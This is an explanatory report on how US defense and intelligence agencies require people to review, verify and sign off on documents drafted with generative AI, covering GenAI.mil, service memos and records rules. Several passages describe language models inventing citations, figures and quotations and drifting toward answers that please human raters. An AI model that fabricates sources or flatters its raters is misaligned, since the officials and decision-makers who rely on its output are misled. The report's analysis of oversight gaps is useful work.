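# Human Review and Sign-off Rules for Generative AI in US Defense and Intelligence

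## How official documents are approved, and what generative AI changes

Human review and sign-off rules set the conditions under which US defense and intelligence agencies let their staff write with generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, that produces new text, images or code from a request. Usually, a person must check the output and take responsibility for it. The rules matter most for products, meaning any official documents that others will rely on, from internal memorandums to reports to Congress or intelligence reports. The main worry is fabrication, often called hallucination, which is output that states as fact a source, quotation, figure or identification that has no basis.

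Agencies already had a system for checking official documents, and the AI rules rely heavily on it. That system developed around documents that people wrote from sources they had read.

### From drafter to releasing official

Suppose a logistics office in the Pentagon wants a general to move a stock of spare parts closer to a port. An action officer, the staff member in charge of the paper, looks up the stock figures, reads the regulation and any earlier decisions, and drafts a memorandum of two or three pages. The draft then goes to the other offices with a stake in it. Budget staff check the cost, lawyers check the legal authority, and each office records whether it agrees or objects. The action officer's supervisor reads the result, asks for changes and sends it up. The general, or a deputy with the power to act, then signs as the releasing official, the person whose approval allows a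 product to leave the office that made it.

The action officer vouches that the figures match the records and that the memorandum describes the regulation correctly. The supervisor vouches that the paper answers the question, that its argument is coherent and that the right offices have seen it. The general vouches for the decision. The Army's traditional ideal is "completed staff work", a paper so finished that the person at the top need only approve or reject it, without rereading the stock records.

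An intelligence report goes through a similar process, with more attention to sources. These reports are called finished intelligence, meaning evaluated analysis written for decision-makers, as distinct from the raw material that agencies collect. An analyst reads raw material such as intercepted messages, satellite images, accounts from human sources, and press reports. The analyst then makes a judgment, such as what a foreign shipyard is building, and cites the reporting behind it. Analysts who cover related subjects comment on the draft. A supervisor then checks whether the evidence supports the judgment, whether the stated confidence is fair, and whether another explanation fits as well. A senior reviewer decides whether the report should go out under the agency's name, at what classification, and to whom. Readers may act on it within hours, and in 2026 one report nearly led to the boarding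 of a Chinese ship.

The analyst, like the action officer, is the person who vouches for having read the sources. A careful supervisor will check a few of them, especially where a claim is surprising, but later signers mostly rely on the first signature. This division of labor is reasonable as long as the first signer has actually read the documents.

### What the software changes

Defense staff can now use generative AI at work through GenAI.mil, the internal portal to commercial models run by the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened it in December 2025 to all service members, civilian employees and contractors for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and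 Starshield AI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data and nothing higher, so analysts must write classified reports elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the department disagreed over contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and Hegseth has told staff to make it part of their daily work.

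A language model generates text that its training makes likely, so it can easily produce a plausible citation whether or not the document exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student facing a hard exam. When nothing in the training separates true statements from plausible false ones, the model will, statistically, produce some false ones. Most tests then reinforce guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of fabrication across all inputs, and training on human ratings pulls models toward answers that agree with the rater. The paper also cites encouraging evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals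 of their own uncertainty.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions with open answers, and the models get no tools, so they cannot look anything up, as the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" from the test. The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

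| Model (effort setting) | Hallucination rate | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | October 28, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | October 28, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | 50% | October 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% | November 17, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% | November 17, 2026 |

The rate is easy to misread. It leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Among the rest, it is the share that the model got wrong, as opposed to partly right or left unanswered:

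incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of all questions correctly, and its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which comes to fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet in November only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly.

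These numbers do not predict how many citations in a Pentagon memorandum will be false. A model that can search, or that has been given the source documents, is doing a different task from the one tested, and the test does not measure how often a model misreports a document it has been given. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a Pentagon news article by Lopez, lists Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government without version numbers. The test results range from 4% to 59%, and the version could account for most of that difference.

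A fabricated citation differs from an ordinary drafting error because the drafter may never have seen a source. An action officer who copies 14% as 41%, or credits a finding to the wrong year's audit, has misreported a real document that they had open. If the supervisor asks to see it, the officer can fetch it, and the mistake comes to light in a minute or two. With a fabricated citation, there may be no document to fetch. The drafter asked an AI tool for a paragraph with references and passed it on, perhaps in good faith, without seeing a source. In that case nobody in the chain has seen one, and the later signers are relying on a first signer who did not check any sources.

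Supervisors also lose some of their warning signs. Clumsy prose, a vague reference or a missing page number used to reveal that a drafter was rushed or didn't know the subject. A model produces smooth sentences and well-formed references whether or not they are accurate. The simple remedy is for the drafter to open every source before passing the paper on. The approval chain then works much as it did before, but the checking takes up time that the software was meant to save.

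### Review, verification and sign-off

Rules and officials often use "review" for any of three activities, which produce very different findings. One paragraph of the spare-parts memorandum can illustrate the differences. It claims that delays fell after an earlier move of stock, and it cites an audit, a service regulation and a journal article.

One supervisor reads the draft for style, cuts a sentence and tidies the references. This is review, in which a person examines the product before it goes further. A second supervisor looks up all three cited sources and finds that the audit is real and contains the figure, the regulation is real but covers a different kind of stock, and the journal has no record of the article. This is verification, which means checking a statement against a source independent of the model that produced it. A third supervisor, hurrying to a meeting, initials the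 page. This is sign-off, the recorded act by which an authorized person approves a product for use or release.

If the first two supervisors also initial the page once they are satisfied, the file holds a name and a date in every case, and a later reader cannot tell from them whether anyone opened the audit.

People who build AI tests have also found that well-made work can contain false claims. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's legal-work test in which graders compare each piece of work with its source documents. Work that meets every item on the grading checklist still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The designers evidently did not trust the checklist alone to catch invented content, and a supervisor reading for structure and tone uses a much looser one.

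Somebody has to find the cited document to confirm a reference, even if a second chatbot's answer supports it. Lopez presents the three products on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Asking Grok about a reference from ChatGPT takes little effort and may well expose a bad one, but Grok's answer is also unsourced and may be a guess.

Whether a review has a real chance of catching a fabrication depends on four conditions:

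- **Time.** If each source takes ten minutes to find and read, the paragraph above needs half an hour. A report with sixty citations needs ten hours. Generative AI shortens the drafting and leaves this figure roughly where it was.
- **Knowledge.** The second supervisor had to know enough about supply rules to see that the regulation, though real, did not apply. Somebody new to the subject would have found the document and moved on.
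- **Access to sources.** The reviewer must be able to open what the product cites. A paywall can prevent this, and in intelligence work so can a restriction on who may see the original reporting.
- **Authority to refuse.** A reviewer who finds a false citation must be able to stop the product. One who can only leave a comment depends on somebody else to act on it.

Review is effective when the reviewer meets all four conditions. If even one is missing, review is often nominal, meaning that it satisfies the rule on paper but is unlikely to catch a fabrication. An expert who has enough time but cannot open the sources can only judge whether the claims sound right, and a model's output tends to sound right. Many officials signed papers they had only skimmed long before chatbots existed, but this usually did little harm because the drafter had read the sources.

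### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The most senior recent directive on the subject is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5. It covers the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role, and it replaces National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's directive on AI. Its four policy "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption and adaptation concern getting commercial models to staff quickly.

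Under assurance, agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within law and policy. They must test and evaluate systems and ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or materially alter a system that US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum uses "verification" here to mean the testing of systems. A model that passes such a test can still invent a journal article months later, and the error will be found only if someone looks for the article.

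The accountability clause bars the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". A general could cite the clause to support the broad principle that people are accountable for what their software does, but it covers only these obligations and does not specify who is accountable for a false footnote.

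No clause in the White House text requires a person to review what a model writes. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that foreign competitors neglect it. The closest the text comes to a duty of review is its definition of controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An agency could meet that definition with activity logs and an off switch, without anyone reading a draft. An order for a training curriculum that covers the limitations of AI relates to only one of the four conditions, knowledge.

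Outside assessments differ mainly on trust. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays, former national security officials Nguyen and Horowitz treat the memo's assurance and accountability language as substantial. Nguyen reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Horowitz finds more continuity with the Biden directive than change, and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz concentrate on weapons, surveillance and the power of AI companies, and say little about checking documents.

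Trump left the detailed rules to others. He gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, and told agency heads to then update their own guidance to match and review it every year. A drafter using GenAI.mil who wants to know what to check and who has to sign must therefore look to lower-level rules, starting with those of the department and the armed services.

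## Department, Navy, Army and Marine Corps guidance on checking AI output

Since September 2023, the Navy, the Department of Defense, the Army and the Marine Corps have each issued guidance on checking generative AI output. The person who prompted the model is responsible for the check. The guidance is short and general. It rarely specifies which sources to check against, does not require a record of the check, and assigns no separate checking duty to the supervisor or the releasing official. The Air Force has no public service-wide rule on checking AI output.

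Five questions help to compare the texts: who must check, what they must check, what they must check it against, how thoroughly, and what proof of the check they must keep. For the spare-parts memorandum, a rule covering all five might require the action officer to open every cited source in an official library, confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it, and file a signed list of the sources opened. None of the service-wide texts requires that much.

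### From advice to "distrust and verify"

Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, issued the earliest of these texts on September 6, 2023. As Federal News Network reported, she wrote that the new tools "must be complemented by human expertise" and called for a thorough human review to counter fabrications. Users had to proofread and fact-check their inputs and the tools' outputs, consider whether sources were credible, and address inaccuracies. The memo was stricter about computer code, which staff had to review and test in a controlled environment, away from live systems, before using it.

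The Navy's list is more concrete than most later guidance, but checking a source's credibility can miss a fabrication. If a model cites a nonexistent article in a respected journal, a user who considers only the journal's reputation will judge the source credible. To detect the fabrication, the user has to look for the article itself.

The Pentagon followed in October 2023 with interim guidance for the whole department, the first output of Task Force Lima, a temporary group created that August to study generative AI. The text is for internal use, so the public knows it from a spokesperson's summary in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. All personnel are accountable for outcomes and decisions that they reach with the software's help, and the department advised users to "verify and cross-check all outputs". Because this is advice and not an order,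 a user who skips the check breaks no rule but is still accountable for the result. The department also encouraged staff to label AI-assisted documents, and it asked its components to document and justify the risks of each use instead of banning the tools.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the memorandum *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) on June 27, 2024. Its main instruction on checking is that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". The Marine Corps repeated the sentence five months later. Both texts use "should", which in official directives normally marks a recommendation, although Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* described the instruction as a mandate.

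Garciga said that users have "sole responsibility for their input and acceptance of output". They are "not inherently responsible" for what the tool produces, but they are responsible for products and decisions made with its help. These statements are consistent if responsibility begins when the user accepts the text. For example, a major who receives a paragraph with an invented regulation has done nothing wrong so far, but accepts the paragraph and becomes responsible for it by pasting it into a memorandum. Garciga also told developers to make sure that users can tell which systems rely on generative AI and can accept or reject its output.

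The background section of the Army memo also mentions a review process. Garciga wrote that because the tools can fabricate information, they need a "robust review process which may include the critical thinking skills of human expertise". The word "may" makes the human expert optional, so an automated check could arguably satisfy the sentence. The memo does not later assign the process to anyone or describe its steps.

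Garciga was much more exact about data than about verifying the text a model produces, which the Army's guidance covered in a single sentence. A command that wants to use government data to build or retrain a tool on a commercial network should first seek approval from Garciga's office, with a description of the tool, plans for the data and for integration, details of any outside contractors and a cybersecurity strategy. The emphasis on data is understandable because the office runs networks.

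Even that sentence can be misunderstood because "use" is undefined. An action officer might think use begins when the memorandum goes to the budget staff, or only when the general signs it. In the second case, the officer could circulate an unchecked draft and expect someone to verify it before signature, while the later signers assume the officer already has.

### Testing the model instead of reviewing its output

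Two weeks after Garciga signed, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, issued its "Guidelines and Guardrails" memorandum on July 12, 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the memo gave components guidance on addressing the risks of generative AI early. That December, the office published a toolkit to put the memo into practice. It takes AI project leaders through each stage of development, with questions to answer, a guide for screening whether generative AI suits the need, and 33 tools added for risks specific to generative AI. It builds on the wider Responsible AI Toolkit, which Tradewind AI, the site that offers it, calls a "self-evaluation resource" for project teams.

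A project team might use the toolkit to learn that a model often invents citations, and then restrict the model to other tasks. That would protect many documents at once but, like the system tests in the June 2026 presidential memorandum, would not check any particular document. The toolkit is not intended for an action officer with a draft due in a few hours.

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the same month, similarly lists fabrications among the technical issues that limit where the department can deploy generative AI, though it notes that commercial and academic work had begun to reduce the problem. The task force wanted leaders to use the software only where it fits, and it recommended education and "plain-language guidance" on what the systems can and cannot do. The summary does not recommend who should review a document. It proposes closing the task force and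 leaves CDAO to continue building and harmonizing the guidelines.

The Marine Corps published *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1) on December 4, 2024. It follows the Army memo closely, often word for word, so the changes are easy to see.

| Subject | U.S. Army, June 2024 | U.S. Marine Corps, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against false output | A "robust review process" | "Continuous testing and evaluation" of models |
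| Accepting output | Users have "sole responsibility" | Users are responsible "once they have accepted the output" |
| Output before acceptance | Users "not inherently responsible" | No equivalent |
| Checking | Users "should distrust and verify all outputs" | Same words |
| Labels | Users "should label" AI-assisted documents | Users are "responsible for labeling" them |

The most important difference is in the first row. Garciga called for a review process, while the Marine Corps called for regular tests to make sure that a model's output "meets reasonable expectations". Individual Marines still have to distrust and verify, but the institutional check is now on the software rather than the writing. The omission of "sole" leaves room for other people to share responsibility for accepting output, though the text names nobody who does. The Marine Corps is firmer than the Army on labels.

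The Marine Corps evidently worked from the Army's text and introduced errors in copying it. NAVMC 5239.1 cites its references by letter, but several of the letters match the Army's list instead of its own. A Marine who looks up "reference e" for the Responsible AI Toolkit finds a 2022 strategy document, and the letter given for the department's five ethical principles leads to a cybersecurity instruction. These are ordinary drafting mistakes, and the correct documents appear elsewhere in the list. But any review before publication missed them, and a reviewer who compared each citation with the list would have caught them.

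### GenAI.mil and the Air Force

In January 2026, the Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its standard platform through a service-wide message, MARADMIN 018/26, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). Paragraph 3.c makes everyone responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying" the platform's output before official use, and holds the user "accountable for any products derived from the system".

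This is firmer than "should", and it partly settles when the check is due, since circulating a draft for approval is surely an official purpose. The message does not mention labels or explain how to verify anything. For that it refers to a February 2025 notice, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced NAVMC 5239.1. A Marine who follows these references therefore ends up back at "distrust and verify".

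GenAI.mil makes some checking easier by letting users upload documents for the model to answer from, so they already have the source. When the platform searches the web or carries out what the Marine message calls "deep research", users still have to open the pages that the answer cites. GenAI.mil includes reminders to double-check everything, according to Joint Base San Antonio, and Hegseth expects the same users to use it daily. The Marine message does not set aside time for the checking.

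The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) came closest to a public rule of this kind. It made users of NIPRGPT, the service's experimental chatbot, "responsible for validating whether the outputs are true and accurate" and described such tools as aids, not authoritative sources. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force then scheduled the chatbot to close on December 31, 2025, and Perez, a reporter at MeriTalk, reported that the service adopted GenAI.mil for both the Air Force and the Space Force.

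The Department of the Air Force's public policy page has no general rule on checking AI output. Several items on the page, including a guide to writing prompts and a 2024 memo on generative AI education, open only with a military identity card, so an internal rule may exist.

Air Combat Command, a large part of the Air Force, does have a binding instruction, *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), which General Adrian Spain signed on May 27, 2026. It applies only to that command's units and excludes the Air National Guard, the Air Force Reserve and the Space Force. The instruction covers all kinds of AI. The governance tasks it lists include evaluating outputs for accuracy, objectivity and the quality of the input, and "cataloging outputs that require human review" because of low accuracy, high risk or poor data.

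The Army and the Marine Corps want users to verify everything, whereas Air Combat Command wants to pick out the outputs that need human review. Selective review can work well for a system that predicts which aircraft part will fail next, because staff can compare past predictions with what happened and send the kinds that are less reliable to a mechanic. A chatbot's paragraph in a one-off memorandum has no such record of accuracy. A fabricated citation in it looks like a real one, so someone would have to check the citation to know that it needed review.

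### Which texts are still in force

The Army memo remains in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or incorporates it into a regulation, so it still appears to be the Army's rule. The U.S. Army (2025) has since added separate guidance on AI records. Both Marine Corps texts were current in June 2026, when Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited them as authority for its policy.

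The status of the department's texts is less certain. The "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo was still in use in July 2025, when public affairs instructions from the Department of Defense (2025) relied on it. The 2023 interim guidance was a stopgap until Task Force Lima produced something more detailed, which suggests that the 2024 memo replaced it. But the Marine Corps cited the interim guidance in MARADMIN 018/26 as part of its authority for moving everyone to GenAI.mil.

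Marine Corps documents treat the Navy's 2023 memo inconsistently. NAVMC 5239.1 lists it as "superseded" and takes definitions from a newer Navy text on developing and using generative AI. Later the same month, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited the 2023 memo without noting that it had been superseded, as did MARADMIN 018/26 in 2026. The "superseded" label is more credible, because a drafter has to know of a replacement to write it, while an old citation can be copied from one message to the next. The definitions quoted in NAVMC 5239.1 do not show what checking the newer Navy text requires. The Navy issued another memo in January 2026, but according to ExecutiveGov, it concerns the choice of tool and ordered all Navy organizations to move to GenAI.mil by April 30.

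The differences matter in a joint office, where an Army major and an Air Force civilian may use the same portal to work on the same paper. The major should label it as AI-assisted, but no public service-wide rule calls for the civilian to do so.

### Answers to the five questions

| Text and status | Who must check | What | Against what | How thoroughly | Proof kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy memo, September 2023, per Federal News Network (probably superseded) | Users | Inputs, outputs and code | Credible sources, unspecified | "Thorough" review; tests for code | None reported |
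| Interim guidance, October 2023, per DefenseScoop (unclear) | Users, as advice | All outputs | Not specified | "Cross-check" | None; labels encouraged |
| U.S. Army, June 2024 (in force) | Users | All outputs | Not specified | "Distrust and verify" | None; label shows AI use |
| "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo and toolkit, 2024, per CDAO (memo in use in July 2025) | Project leaders | The AI system | Questions in the toolkit | At each stage of development | Assessment of the system |
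| U.S. Marine Corps, December 2024 (in force) | Users | All outputs | Not specified | "Distrust and verify" | None; label shows AI use |
| Department of the Air Force, July 2025 (chatbot closed) | Users | Outputs | Not specified | Whether "true and accurate" | None |
| U.S. Marine Corps, January 2026 (in force) | All personnel | GenAI.mil output for official use | Not specified | "Critically" | None |
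| Air Combat Command, May 2026 (in force, one command) | No individual named | Risky or inaccurate outputs | Not specified | Not specified | Catalog of outputs needing review |

The services agree on who must check AI output and, except for Air Combat Command, on what they must check. They leave the last three questions almost entirely to the user. "Cross-check" implies a second source, but a user could count a second chatbot's answer as one. "Distrust" describes an attitude, and it does not help a reader confirm a figure from a cited audit without having the audit.

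Labels are the closest thing to a record of checking, but they show only that AI helped write the document, not whether the drafter opened the sources. GenAI.mil also keeps a history of each user's chats, which could later show what the model wrote but not what the drafter did next.

Marine Corps University goes further by naming the sources to check against. Its staff must verify AI-generated content against "verified institutional and Service-level doctrine and policy", and must never let AI be the "sole source" of truth behind an administrative decision. This standard suits a university office, where most claims concern rules, but it would not help the logistics officer check a stock figure, which comes from a database. The same policy urges staff to use AI tools widely, which is evidence that a local command can name its sources in one sentence without discouraging their use.

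### The supervisor and the releasing official

If the action officer drafts the spare-parts memorandum with GenAI.mil and the general signs it without opening the portal, the officer is clearly a "System User" under the Army memo and should verify the output. It is unclear whether the general is also one. The memo's glossary defines "use case" and "data steward" but not "system user". Garciga holds users responsible for decisions they make with the software's help, and the general does make such a decision, though indirectly. But a signer who never saw the model's output can hardly have accepted or rejected it, and the memo contains no instruction to ask whether anyone checked it.

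The 2026 Marine Corps message comes closer to covering signers. It requires "all personnel" to verify output before official use, and a colonel who signs a document is using its contents. But the next sentence makes "the user" accountable for the product. The colonel may not know that a model wrote any of it unless the drafter followed the labeling rule in NAVMC 5239.1.

The guidance mostly gives leaders duties other than checking AI output. Rathbun made each Navy organization's leaders accountable for the unintended consequences of its users' work, which gave them a reason to care about checking but did not assign them any. The Army and the Marine Corps want commands to keep track of their AI tools and apply risk frameworks to them. Air Combat Command's commanders must set up procedures for reporting misuse.

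A supervisor should still review an AI-assisted memorandum as carefully as any other. But none of the texts tells the supervisor to ask whether the drafter read the sources, even though that has become the most useful question about an AI-assisted draft.

In *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, DeLaCerda (2024), an Air Force major and lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed that every AI-assisted document cite each generated passage and state that a human has verified the generated text. The statement refers to "a human" and not "the author" because an action officer usually drafts what somebody else signs, and DeLaCerda wanted either of them, or another member of staff, to be free to do the checking. Under the proposal, a claim should be removed if the checker can find no outside source for it.

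That last rule is stricter than anything in the official texts. But the flexible wording could let the general and the action officer each believe that the other was the human checker. Adding the checker's name would remove the doubt.

Leaving the duty with the user alone also has advantages. The user knows what they asked the model and which passages it wrote, so they can check those passages faster than anyone else. A second mandatory check takes more time and may make the first checker less careful. But with only one checker, a fabrication can reach the reader when that person is careless, rushed or new to the subject.

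### A checklist for Marines

Semper Admin's *Practical SI Use for Marines* turns the general rule in paragraph 3.c of MARADMIN 018/26 into a set of steps. Semper Admin is a web portal that explains Marine administrative rules in plain language, and "SI" is its term for AI tools. The page explains orders but is not itself an order. Its steps are to read the output carefully, verify every fact against authoritative sources, verify every citation and number, and then compare the whole output with what the Marine knows of the subject.

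To check an AI-generated paragraph on leave policy that cites a Marine Corps message by number, quotes a sentence from it and gives a limit in days, a Marine would first search the official archive for the message. If it exists, the Marine would find the quoted sentence, compare the limit, and look for a later message that cancels or changes the one cited. The portal warns that AI can fail at each of these points: it can invent messages, get numbers and dates wrong, misquote policy, miscalculate figures and give outdated information. Its example of a fabrication is "MARADMIN 999/27". Invented message numbers look normal because official ones follow a regular pattern.

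Under the checklist, the Marine must check every item against authoritative sources. The official texts leave open both what to check against and how much to check. The page also covers lack of time, which the official texts do not address. It recommends conventional methods for urgent, high-stakes work when nobody has the capacity to verify the output, and for text that will go to the public without further review.

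Like the other guidance, it does not require proof that the Marine checked the output. Its list of records to keep includes a completed training course, notes on useful workflows and "verification habits established", but not a list of the sources the Marine opened.

The page also wrongly tells Marines that written products need no formal annotation, based on the *Guiding Principles* of December 2024, which the Marine Corps wrote for its communication staff. NAVMC 5239.1, which the page does not list among its references, makes users responsible for labeling any document that AI helped to create. A Marine who relied on the portal alone would omit a label that the service's guidance requires. The Marine would discover the mistake only by looking up the governing text, which the portal recommends doing to check chatbot output.

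### The case for short rules

A rule of one or two sentences can suit many kinds of task and adds little paperwork. A GenAI.mil user might ask for a farewell speech, a summary of a regulation and a table of fuel costs, and a procedure strict enough for the fuel costs would be far too strict for the speech. CDAO reported tens of millions of prompts from more than 1.6 million people in the platform's first six months. A form that took one minute per prompt would require about 167,000 hours for every ten million prompts, or more than eighty years of full-time work for one person.

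General rules also last longer than instructions for a particular tool. The Air Force's FAQ covered NIPRGPT, which closed less than six months after the service cleared the FAQ for release. The Marine Corps replaced its October 2024 message on generative AI within fifteen months. Garciga's memo is not tied to any one chatbot, and it applied to GenAI.mil from the day the portal opened.

A third argument is that long procedures can lead to local bans, because a commander who cannot tell whether a unit is complying may simply forbid the software. The Space Force did something similar in 2023, when it barred generative AI from any work publication, even with public information as the input, according to Federal News Network. The Army and the Marine Corps both discourage commands from imposing such bans. Bans also create a security risk, since staff without an approved tool may turn to a public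 one. Task Force Lima wanted the department to expand its own chatbots quickly to keep sensitive information out of commercial services.

These are good reasons to keep the service-wide rule short and let commands add detail for weightier documents, as Marine Corps University has done. They don't explain why the rules omit which sources to check against and how to prove the check was done, because one sentence can cover both. DeLaCerda quotes a federal judge in Texas who requires a certificate on the use of generative AI. Parties must attest either that the software will draft no part of any filing, or that any AI-drafted language will be checked for accuracy "using print reporters or traditional legal data bases ...". That sentence specifies who checks, what they check and which sources they use, and the certificate records the promise to check. A service could require the same for any product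 that cites sources, without requiring it for a farewell speech.

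## Rules that prescribe an approval procedure or a record

Three official texts do more than instruct users to check what a model writes. The Department of Defense's public affairs instruction requires a plan for approving AI output before the public sees it. The Army's 2025 records guidance requires system owners to keep prompts and output, and the Department of Energy's policy requires more checking where a mistake would do more harm. None requires reviewers to record which facts they verified or which sources they used.

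A rule can require a named approver, so that a known person has authority over the product, and a disclosure, so that readers know AI helped make it. An office can meet both requirements without anyone opening a source, but a rule can also require evidence of checking, such as a list of the sources the reviewer opened.

### A plan for public affairs

The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called DoD Instruction 5400.19, took effect on July 28, 2025. It applies across the department but only to public affairs work, which includes writing news releases, answering reporters and running official social media accounts. Before a component, such as an armed service or a combatant command, uses generative AI to produce information for the public, it must have a plan for "oversight and approval" of the output.

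The plan must specify who will review the output and how the office will tell the public about its use of AI. The instruction lets the component choose the reviewer. It sets no minimum rank and does not bar the drafter from serving as the reviewer.

The instruction is more specific about what to verify than the general service rules are. Reviewers might confirm that a statement comes from the person or organization credited with it, that it reflects authoritative sources, and that newer sources have not proved it wrong or outdated. But the list begins with "may include, as applicable", so a component can leave these checks out of its plan. The instruction does require reviewers to verify the "appropriateness" of releasing the output, a broader and vaguer standard than accuracy. A reviewer thinking mainly about secrecy and tone could apply that standard without checking any numbers.

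### One press release and one photograph

The instruction contains two decision matrices, one for whether to use generative AI and one for whether to add a notice. Components may write their own versions if these are at least as strict.

Suppose an Army base wants to publicize a bridge-building exercise. A sergeant in the press office asks GenAI.mil for a release that quotes the commander and gives the number of soldiers taking part.

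The first matrix has twelve questions. Four are about the tool: whether the department has approved it for its networks, whether staff will keep non-public information out of publicly accessible tools, whether anyone has tested it for public affairs work, and whether there is a plan to monitor it. GenAI.mil is an approved internal portal, so the first two are easy to answer, but the office still needs the test and the monitoring plan. The fifth question is about the oversight plan. Two more are about whether AI helps the office inform the public more effectively and whether it fits the office's aims. For routine releases, the sergeant can probably answer all seven from paperwork the office only had to prepare once.

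Under question eight, the office must not publish output that it cannot verify as appropriate for release. A careful reviewer would ask the commander about the quotation, compare the number with the exercise roster, and look for a more recent roster. This would expose an invented quotation or a wrong number. The reviewer named in the plan then approves the output. That person may also be the releasing official, but the instruction does not require it.

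The notice matrix separates AI that creates content central to the product from AI that only edits it. Its three rows cover subjects from national security to routine, templated announcements, but the requirements are the same in each. Because the model drafted the sergeant's release, a notice is mandatory. If the sergeant had written the release and used the model only to smooth the sentences, the matrix would recommend a notice but not require one, unless readers might otherwise misunderstand or the release carried the sergeant's byline.

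The notice must explain the purpose or extent of the AI use and state that staff reviewed the information and verified that it is appropriate for release. The same details go into the file's metadata. Staff must also be able to identify the AI-generated parts if asked.

The sergeant also has a photograph of the exercise and uses a generative tool to remove a parked truck from the riverbank. The first eight questions apply again, with the same reviewer, and the last four deal with images. The office must cite AI use on any image that AI created or edited, even if the edit was small. The caption must describe the change, and a photorealistic result must be labeled "photo illustration".

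Finally, the office asks whether people could mistake the result for a photograph. In this case they would, because the sergeant wanted a convincing picture of a riverbank without a truck. The office must then rework the image, for example by placing cut-out soldiers on a drawn map, until it is plainly an illustration even if another user removes the label. Publishing the original photograph would be simpler.

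The matrix is less clear about minor corrections. The instruction counts noise reduction as a corrective modification, which the caption need not describe. But a photograph cleaned up with generative AI looks like a photograph, so a reviewer who takes the last question literally might send it back for rework.

The image rule is stronger than the text rule because it does not depend on the label. A newspaper can copy two paragraphs of the press release without the notice at the bottom, and an AI-written quotation will then look like any other. Official accounts must keep the notice when they share the release, but newspapers do not have to.

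### What the Army must keep

The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) concerns what happened before the product was finished. It was signed by Leonel Garciga, the Army chief information officer who was also behind the "distrust and verify" memo. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) dates it to August 26. The Army document gives the main duties to system and application owners, the people in charge of the software, rather than to drafters or reviewers.

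Owners must retain all user interactions "as official records", including prompts and AI-generated content, and must capture each iteration. If an Army major asks a model three times for the paragraph on spare parts, the system should keep all three answers. But the memo also requires owners to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records, which implies that some do not, and to document their criteria and reasoning. It doesn't require anyone to document any other decision, such as the major's decision to keep a citation or the general's decision to sign.

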